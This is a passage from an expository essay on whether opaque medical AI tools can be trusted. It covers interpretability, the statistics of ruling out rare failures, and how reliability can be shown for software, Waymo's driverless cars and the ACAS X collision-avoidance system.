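Babic and colleagues think explanations matter more for rationing than for diagnosis. If software decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, accepting somewhat lower accuracy to make the procedure fair. But the British jurors mostly chose accuracy over explanations when they considered how to match donated kidneys to patients.

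### From an accurate tool to a good decision

Other critics share London's concern for outcomes but doubt that a more accurate tool will necessarily improve them. Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may reasonably prefer a less accurate tool that they understand. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and one said it "doesn't have to be very accurate".

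Doctors' preferences matter because a tool they ignore helps nobody. Suppose an opaque tool would prevent ten deaths a year if doctors used it in every suitable case, and a readable one would prevent eight. If doctors used the opaque tool in 40% of those cases and the readable one in 80%, the opaque tool would prevent 4 deaths a year and the readable one 6.4.

The argument depends on how large that difference in use is. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject algorithms that seemed opaque. But most of the British clinicians interviewed about ECGs did not particularly want to know how an accurate program worked. Doctors' preferences may also change with training or experience with a tool. If explanations make doctors use a tool more, doctors may also follow more of its wrong advice.

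Buijsman argues more broadly that people usually make the final decision after seeing an AI system's output, so the system's accuracy does not determine the outcome. His best evidence is an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants with help from an AI tool. Recruiters given an 85% accurate tool did worse and put in less effort than those given a 75% accurate one.

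The recruiters' results show that a better tool can lead to worse decisions, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that explanations have done little to improve decisions in most experiments. He responds that participants usually could not predict the system's outputs any better after seeing the explanations, so they hadn't really understood the system. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could dismiss any explanation that fails to help as inadequate. His stronger evidence comes from a few studies in which explanations made answers easier to check and reduced over-reliance.

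Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these problems, its outcomes give no reason to reject it. His position is therefore close to London's, whose proposed trials would measure how patients fare when doctors use a tool, including any harm from over-reliance. Buijsman's argument is most effective against people who would accept a tool on its test score alone.

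His own proposal is that people must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily the AI system that contributed to it. He would therefore avoid systems whose output is almost the same as the decision, and gives three examples of other roles for AI:

- For suspected sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results.
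- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a woman has further tests if either flags a possible cancer.
- At a health insurer, software pays straightforward claims automatically. An employee assesses the rest without help from AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

These arrangements let people give real reasons for most decisions that matter, but some of what the AI systems do remains unexplained. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a crucial test, nobody may be able to say why. When only the AI system flags a woman, she goes for further tests and nobody can give her a medical reason. That seems acceptable if the tests soon provide a clear answer, though she may still face the anxiety and burden of a false alarm.

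### Whether approximate explanations are good enough

A strict requirement to explain the AI system itself would be hard to meet. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients transparent. Buijsman agrees that these methods fall short, and points out that a strict requirement would keep opaque systems out of high-risk work even where they could improve decisions. A weaker rule might accept reasonably faithful approximations of the system. Babic and colleagues warn that this would limit developers to models that are easy to approximate, which may be less accurate for complex tasks.

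Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think approximations can be useful without meeting that standard. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons do not match how they reached their judgements. A post hoc explanation might likewise help a doctor predict how the AI's output would change if a blood result were different, so she could better judge how much weight to give that output.

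They also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists followed the tool more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, which is the effect a good explanation should have. But other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin as evidence that explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, while Buijsman lists it among those that found little or no improvement in reliance or performance. Both could be right, because people can understand a system better without making better decisions.

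An AI explanation, like a scientific model, can be useful even though it is approximate. Engineers can safely ignore friction in some calculations because they know roughly how large an error this causes, but a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no such estimate. The heat map would be much more useful if someone had measured how often, and for which patients, it misrepresents the AI system.

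Explanations can also help doctors justify decisions when combined with other information. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which cover topics such as how a company designed a system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's intended users. These can give a doctor reasons to trust the tool in general, but do not show whether it is right about a particular patient.

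### How far a model resembles a drug

London's argument relies heavily on comparing AI tools with drugs such as aspirin and lithium, and Babic and colleagues defend a similar comparison. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they reasonably trust it because a regulator has approved it and other experts have examined it. An AI tool could earn trust in the same way.

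The comparison between an opaque AI tool and a drug that works for unknown reasons is weaker when the tool recommends a treatment. A doctor who does not know how lithium works can still explain that she prescribed it because the patient has severe mood swings and lithium helped similar people in trials. If an opaque tool chooses a drug, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to that choice. A diagnostic tool is more like a new blood test that detects a disease for unknown reasons. Doctors could reasonably use such a test if good studies supported it.

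A drug is also more stable than many AI models. Each tablet contains the same substance that was tested in the trial. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An update can improve average accuracy and still harm some patients. Suppose it raises a tool's accuracy from 95% to 97% for nineteen in twenty patients but lowers it from 95% to 75% for the rest. Overall accuracy rises to 95.9%, but errors in the smaller group become five times as common.

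Even a model that never changes can become less accurate. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that rates the severity of cancer and has learned that patients living near a toxic factory are more likely to have a serious form. If the factory closes and the risk disappears, the program may start to overstate how severe these patients' cancers are. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a patient who didn't need the operation looks just like one it cured.

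A trial of an AI tool supports a narrower conclusion than a trial of a drug, one that applies to the tested version, used with similar equipment on similar patients. Drugs' effects can also change, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and doctors prescribe drugs to people who are older or sicker than those in the trials. But medical knowledge often lets doctors predict which differences matter. For example, they may reduce a dose for a patient whose kidneys remove the drug slowly. With an opaque network, a medically meaningless difference, such as a new make of scanner, might matter a great deal.

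Several kinds of evidence could extend that conclusion. Developers could report accuracy separately for different scanners, hospitals and groups of patients, and repeat those tests before releasing each update. Hospitals could keep comparing outputs with confirmed diagnoses, including for some patients the tool called healthy. Randomised trials could show whether patients do better when doctors use the tool, and could reveal overtreatment that ordinary monitoring misses. None of this requires explaining individual outputs. But someone has to decide which groups to examine separately, and an explanation can suggest grothat nobody had considered.

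### Whether accuracy and interpretability trade off

Hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability only if interpretable models are less accurate. Many people assume they are. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and interpretability in 2016. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, particularly for data made up of meaningful features such as age and blood results.

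Caruana and colleagues report results that support Rudin. They compared several models on pneumonia deaths and on a much larger set of records about hospital readmission within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Graphs for single features | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
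| Graphs for single features and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model did slightly better than the opaque ones at predicting deaths and practically as well at predicting returns to hospital. Caruana considers it as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. The simplest model, logistic regression, came last on both tasks, so researchers who compared only that with an opaque model would have found a trade-off between accuracy and readability that disappears with a better readable model.

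Babic and colleagues expect simpler models to lose accuracy on images and genetic sequences, which contain enormous numbers of values that mean little on their own. But Rudin and Radin cite image networks that researchers made more interpretable without losing much accuracy, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain even for images. Buijsman cites four studies, covering areas such as fraud detection and public policy, that found no clear relationship between accuracy and explainability. However, no interpretable model can yet do the general work of a large language model for hospitals that want it.

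Readability is also a matter of degree. The best pneumonia model has 56 graphs. A developer can study them one at a time, but a busy doctor could look only at the few that most affected a patient's score.

The pneumonia case also shows that measured accuracy can be misleading in such comparisons. If the researchers corrected the asthma graph so that asthma raised a patient's risk, the model would probably score worse on the old records, because patients with asthma died less often. But it would be safer for deciding whom to send home. Researchers therefore need to compare interpretable and opaque models on the decision doctors will use them to make. Rudin would allow an opaque model in high-stakes work only if no interpretable model could match its accuracy. London could accept that rule if accuracy were measured on that decision, since patients would lose nothing by it.

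## How much testing it takes to rule out rare errors

London would let doctors use an opaque tool once tests had shown that it works. If a tool misread one scan in five, a hospital would find out within days. Rare errors are much harder to test for, because a test can easily end before the first one happens. A clean record may therefore reflect either a very good tool or luck.

### What a test without errors shows

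Suppose a tool misses each cancer with probability p, regardless of whether it missed any others. The probability that it finds n cancers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that misses 10% of cancers would still find 20 in a row about 12% of the time, so a clean run of 20 is weak evidence against a 10% miss rate.

By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one that makes the probability exactly 5%:

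$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value of p is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which means that a tool with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 people screened had cancer. A tool that found all 50 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tool would have to find 299 cancers without a miss, which means screening about 60,000 people if 0.5% of them have cancer. A single miss would raise the requirement to 473 cancers, or about 95,000 people. The useful tool in that example missed five of the 50, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 20%, twice what the clinic observed.

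A developer can avoid screening 60,000 people by testing a tool on scans of 299 known cancers from hospital archives. But an archive contains only cancers that somebody eventually found. The ones that everybody missed may well be the hardest to see, so the tool could do better on the archive than in a clinic.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 299 scans came from about 100 women, with three scans each, and the tool always flagged either all of a woman's scans or none. The test would then amount to about 100 trials, and the upper limit would be 3% instead of 1%.

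The upper limit on the miss rate can also be much higher for a particular group than for the average patient. If 15 of the 299 cancers were in women with breast implants, a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 18% for those women. To show a rate below 1% for them, a developer would have to test the system on another 284 such cancers.

### One failure in a billion flights

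Software that controls an aircraft has to fail far less often than once in a hundred cases. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that software meets an assumed requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

Software that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

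Waiting for one failure is also the least demanding version of the test, and it gives a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than required would mean running the 10,000 copies for about 342 years without a failure.

The problem is less severe for software that people consult rarely and can test quickly. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, and an error on any of them could be the fatal one. Software that processes one input an hour has only ten chances to fail in the same time. Engineers don't have to wait an hour between tests either, because they can supply the inputs one after another. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to the first failure if each test took a tenth of a second:

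| Inputs in normal use | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They considered these figures optimistic because software that runs rarely usually takes longer to process each input, and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

A mammography tool is near the favourable end of this range. It reads a few images per patient, a computer can run it on thousands of stored images overnight, and a 1% miss rate is a far easier target than one failure in a billion flights. The difficulty is establishing the right answers, because a developer needs a confirmed diagnosis for each of the 299 cancers and enough follow-up of the women labelled healthy to be fairly sure that they were.

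### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test

Engineers normally test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test it again, rather than running it for years and watching. As failures become rarer, they can fit a curve to the improvement and use it to predict how reliable the program will be after the next fix. This seems to let them estimate very low failure rates without observing them.

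Butler and Finelli examined how the failure rate fell as testers removed faults from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% after the first six fixes. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. For software that processes ten inputs a second, one failure in a billion flights is about three failures in every 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reached that rate after 23 fixes.

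The testers would have to find the 23rd fault before they could fix it, and by then the program would fail so rarely that finding the fault would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve continues unchanged into a range where nobody has checked it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Some faults cause failures far more often than others, and testing tends to reveal those first. Each later fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it brings less benefit. In a military-style command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time between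 failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also make things worse. Most of the prediction methods assume that each repair works, or that occasional bad repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that this assumption is unsafe for critical software, because a new fault could be far more dangerous than the one it replaced. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which is the test engineers had hoped to avoid. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

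### What a clean record lets people claim

Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem by asking how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep going. For an observer with no prior opinion about its failure rate, they derive a simple rule:

$$P(\text{no failure for a further time } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Here t₀ is the time the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run for another million is about 0.1%. To have even odds of running for another billion hours without failure, it would need to have already run for a billion.

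An observer can start with a more favourable opinion of the program, based on evidence such as how engineers built it, but the test then adds very little. In one example, an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. She can conclude this only if she more or less believed it before the test began.

They conclude that even if the best engineering practice produced extremely reliable software, nobody could be sure it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. Better statistics would not help much, because the problem is a lack of evidence. This conclusion does not rule out such software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

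They therefore recommend being sceptical of such requirements and, where possible, designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on meeting them. Guidelines for British nuclear power at the time told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A test of about 30,000 demands with no failures could support a claim at that limit, which would take a lot of work but not centuries. Any further protection has to come from elsewhere, such as separate safety mechanisms.

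### The miles that driverless cars have driven

Driverless car testing is the best-documented attempt to collect this kind of evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

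That is the easiest of three questions they considered, and the others require much more driving:

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

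The last row assumes that the cars are 20% better and allows a one-in-five chance that the test will fail to show it. Measuring the injury rate takes far fewer miles because injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before the public used them.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven almost the distance in the first row. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total was 170 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month and should have passed 275 million in early July. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still stands, because Waymo accumulated these miles by running a public service with thousands of cars, which exposed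 the public to the risk before the evidence was available.

### Three fatal crashes

Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars as of August 2026 and reported that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a speeding SUV hit an empty Waymo and the car behind it from the rear after the Waymo had stopped at a red light. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. In its report to the US road safety regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo said its car was slowing to turn into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle ran into the back of it. The rider fell into the road, and another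 car hit him and drove away.

In the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, a driver hit a man who was crossing the road, and the impact pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Of the three crashes, only this one falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which end in June and do not include Dallas.

With events to count, the upper limit rises. If m is the number of events that the true rate would produce on average over the test, the limit after k events is the value of m for which k or fewer would happen just 5% of the time:

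$$e^{-m}\left(1+m+\frac{m^2}{2!}+\dots+\frac{m^k}{k!}\right)=0.05$$

For no events, m is 3.00, which gives the 3/n rule again. For one event it is 4.74, and for two it is 6.30.

| Fatal events counted | Upper limit | Limit over 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed for a limit of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.32 | 578 million |

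A fair comparison has to include deaths in crashes that the Waymo car did not cause, because the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths among people whose cars were hit from behind at red lights. With two fatal crashes, the data cannot rule out a rate twice the human one. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance, and there would be two or fewer 43% of the time. The record so far is consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers or no safer.

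The benchmark is only a rough match. It is a national figure from 2013 that covers every kind of road, while Waymo's cars drove mostly on city streets. It also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two cars in a fatal crash, so counting every fatal crash a Waymo was in makes its record look somewhat worse. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, saying it has not yet driven enough miles.

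### What Waymo's record does show

Less severe crashes are frequent enough to count. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or roughly 183 instead of 1,024.

Quartz reports a criticism from the *Los Angeles Times* that serious crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions. This is true of deaths, but the difference between three crashes and 58 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 95% upper limit after three events is 7.75, and even that would put Waymo's rate at less than a seventh of the human one. If the comparison is misleading, one of its assumptions must be wrong.

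The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. The reviewers thought Waymo could have prevented few of the 78. The mistakes its cars did make were mostly stopping in a bad place or for too long.

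### Software that changes during the count

The formulas assume that every mile tests the same system, but Waymo's total combines miles driven over several years by all versions of its software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every update and every change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that miles driven before an update could not be counted for the new version, and that each version lasted a month. At 17 million miles a month, a version with no deaths would have an upper limit of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. No version would last long enough to establish that its death rate was as low as the human one. But a month without a serious injury would give an upper limit of 0.18 per million miles, just below the human benchmark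 of 0.21.

Miles driven by earlier versions are some evidence about a new one, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much. Waymo defends combining versions because splitting the data would leave too little in each part. It also notes that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers studying automatic braking similarly group several manufacturers' systems. These are good reasons to combine versions when measuring how Waymo's service has affected safety so far. Waymo acknowledges that whether the next version is safe is a separate question, and it relies on other evidence to decide that before each release.

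In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In December 2025, it had recalled cars for passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo said that it had updated the software in every affected car by November 2025. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The inquiry has not yet settled whether the fault persists, but Littlewood and Strigini's warning about assuming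 that repairs work applies here.

### Comparable roads and drivers

The miles also have to resemble the driving they are used to judge. Waymo meets this condition fairly well for the streets where it already operates. It compares its cars with human crash rates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the public data on how far people drive don't include it. The five cities get little snow, so there is almost no evidence about how the cars drive in it. Critics also point out that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance, which limits where the result applies but doesn't make it wrong for those roads.

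Self-driving cars do not always stay within their operational domain. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI describes this as one of the most dramatic crashes Waymo had recently reported, but it would not appear in Waymo's comparison, which leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo uses this rule because police records of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles. But the rule omits some of the harm done by a car that stops where it shouldn't, which is the mistake Waymo's cars seem to make most.

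The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful driver would want a comparison with sober, careful drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Koopman adds that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to pick a favorable baseline, for instance by counting only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault. Waymo avoids this by counting crashes regardless of who caused them. The baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

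Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, so an outside study is especially valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged for themselves which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

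The results for individual cities agree less well. The institute found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), whereas Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the streets its cars use. Because of these differences, the overall conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less is much more reliable than any exact percentage.

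### Errors that nobody counts

A count of failures is useful only if people notice the failures and report them. Waymo probably meets this condition better for crashes than human drivers. Federal rules require it to report any crash that causes an injury or sets off an airbag, and its cars record what happens around them. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious ones, because it has no good estimate of how many of those go unreported.

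Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute does not think the reporting system is good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

Crash counts leave out dangerous errors that cause no crash. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arms out after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car. Nobody was hurt. St-Pierre reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six. A fleet could keep making such errors and still have an excellent crash rate, until one of its cars hit a child stepping out from in front of a bus.

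A record with no known failures is weaker evidence if some failures go unnoticed. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, n trials with no known failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. A car crash is hard to overlook, so d is close to 1, but a clinic can easily fail to learn that its tool missed a cancer. If the clinic learned of only half the missed cancers, 299 cancers with no known miss would support a limit of 2%, and it would have to test about twice as many to lower the limit to 1%.

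## Evidence beyond direct testing

Hospitals and aircraft makers seldom have time for tests long enough to rule out rare errors directly, so engineers supplement shorter tests with other evidence. They can draw on what they already know about a system, simulate dangerous situations, prove facts about the software, or add a second system to catch the first one's errors. Each method relies on an assumption to reduce the testing needed, and fails if that assumption is wrong.

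### What a prior belief is worth

Suppose an engineer has good grounds to be 90% sure that a component has no faults. She wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. To apply Bayes' rule, she has to spread the other 10% of her belief over possible failure rates, but she has no basis for choosing how.

Conservative Bayesian inference removes the choice by putting the whole 10% where it weakens her conclusion most. Here that is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A much worse component would probably have failed during the test, and a better one would meet her target. After n trials without a failure, her belief that the component has no fault is:

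$$P(\text{no fault})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}$$

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 trials, compared with about 30,000 by the 3/n rule. The comparison is loose, because the 3/n rule only limits how often a bad component would pass the test, while the 7,500 trials make her 95% sure of this component. The saving also depends heavily on where she starts:

| Belief in "no fault" before the test | Failure-free trials needed to be 95% sure |
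|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. A developer who is already 90% sure that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as humans. A developer who is only 10% sure at the start needs 476 million.

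For conventional software, a track record could justify the belief that a system is free of dangerous faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, proved free of such faults after long use. For trained networks the answer is discouraging, since even the best image-recognition networks still make some errors. The belief is more credible for a simple, conventionally programmed part of the system, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop.

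A more modest belief about a network might still help. Suppose a developer is 90% sure, from the record of similar tools, that a mammography tool misses at most 0.5% of cancers. By the same method, the developer could be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 1% after 149 cancers without a miss. Without the prior belief, that would take 299. But the similar tools may have been used with different scanners and patients. With that prior, the method could also never support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.5%, however long the test.

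### Old records and incomplete ones

The same kind of calculation can be used to apply evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) examines how much a self-driving car's record of driving through a city's winter without a failure should count in summer. Engineers tend either to keep all of an old record or to discard it. The researchers instead assume that an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because 9% of summer driving situations are hazardous, compared with 14% in winter.

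In the example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. That 10% is a judgement, since no formula derives it from the weather figures. The example also assumes that the software stays the same, so it does not show how much evidence Waymo's old miles provide about a new version.

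The word "conservative" can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the calculation is cautious only relative to a particular record, statistical model and claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor in a car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but whose log may record only that it failed.

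If the monitor never fails, not knowing the types of failure makes no difference. But suppose it fails once, just after an assessor has become 95% confident in it. In one case, an assessor who considers the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. A good monitor might almost never fail in one of the two ways, so a single failure of that type can be strong evidence that the monitor is bad, and an assessor who doesn't know the type would miss that evidence.

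Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing failure-free record raises the worst-case confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failures may just mean that the car has had a long spell of easy driving.

### Simulating rare dangers

In an afternoon, a simulator can produce situations that a driver might meet once in a lifetime. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But if a simulator generates situations only as often as they occur in the real world, it wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving.

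Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more often its situation occurs in the world than in the simulator:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

N is the number of runs, and F_i is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. f(x_i) is the probability that run i's situation occurs in the world, and q(x_i) is its probability in the simulator.

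Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and engineers make this happen in half of 2,000 simulated trips. The car hits the child in ten of these trips. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000, or one collision in a million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce ten collisions.

The estimate is accurate only if the engineers chose the right danger to simulate. Even if the other 1,000 trips, with no child, all end safely, that shows only that the car fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such trips. If the car also hits cyclists once in 10,000 trips, the simulation would probably not reveal this, and the true rate would be about a hundred times the estimate. The engineers must also know how often children run into the road in real traffic.

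The simulator can also be wrong about what happens next. If simulated children are easier for the car's cameras to see than real ones, more runs will make the result more precise without correcting the error. Engineers can compare simulated and real driving in ordinary conditions, but they have the least real data on rare events, which are what they most need the simulator for.

### ACAS X and the search for failures

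Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop a successor, ACAS X. Its designers described mathematically how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer worked out advice that would reduce collisions without raising too many unnecessary alerts.

Engineers judged ACAS X largely on simulated aircraft encounters. Their main measure was the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), ACAS X was safer than TCAS in these simulations and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. The standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard in September 2018.

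A low average rate does not show how the remaining collisions happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for these collisions by having a learning program control the chance events in a simulator, such as sensor errors and pilots' responses. The program searches for a sequence of events that causes a near collision, and scores each step by the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest score is the most likely route to a failure. Three mishaps with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 1,000 combined) would score higher than two with a probability of 1 in 100 each (1 in 10,000 combined).

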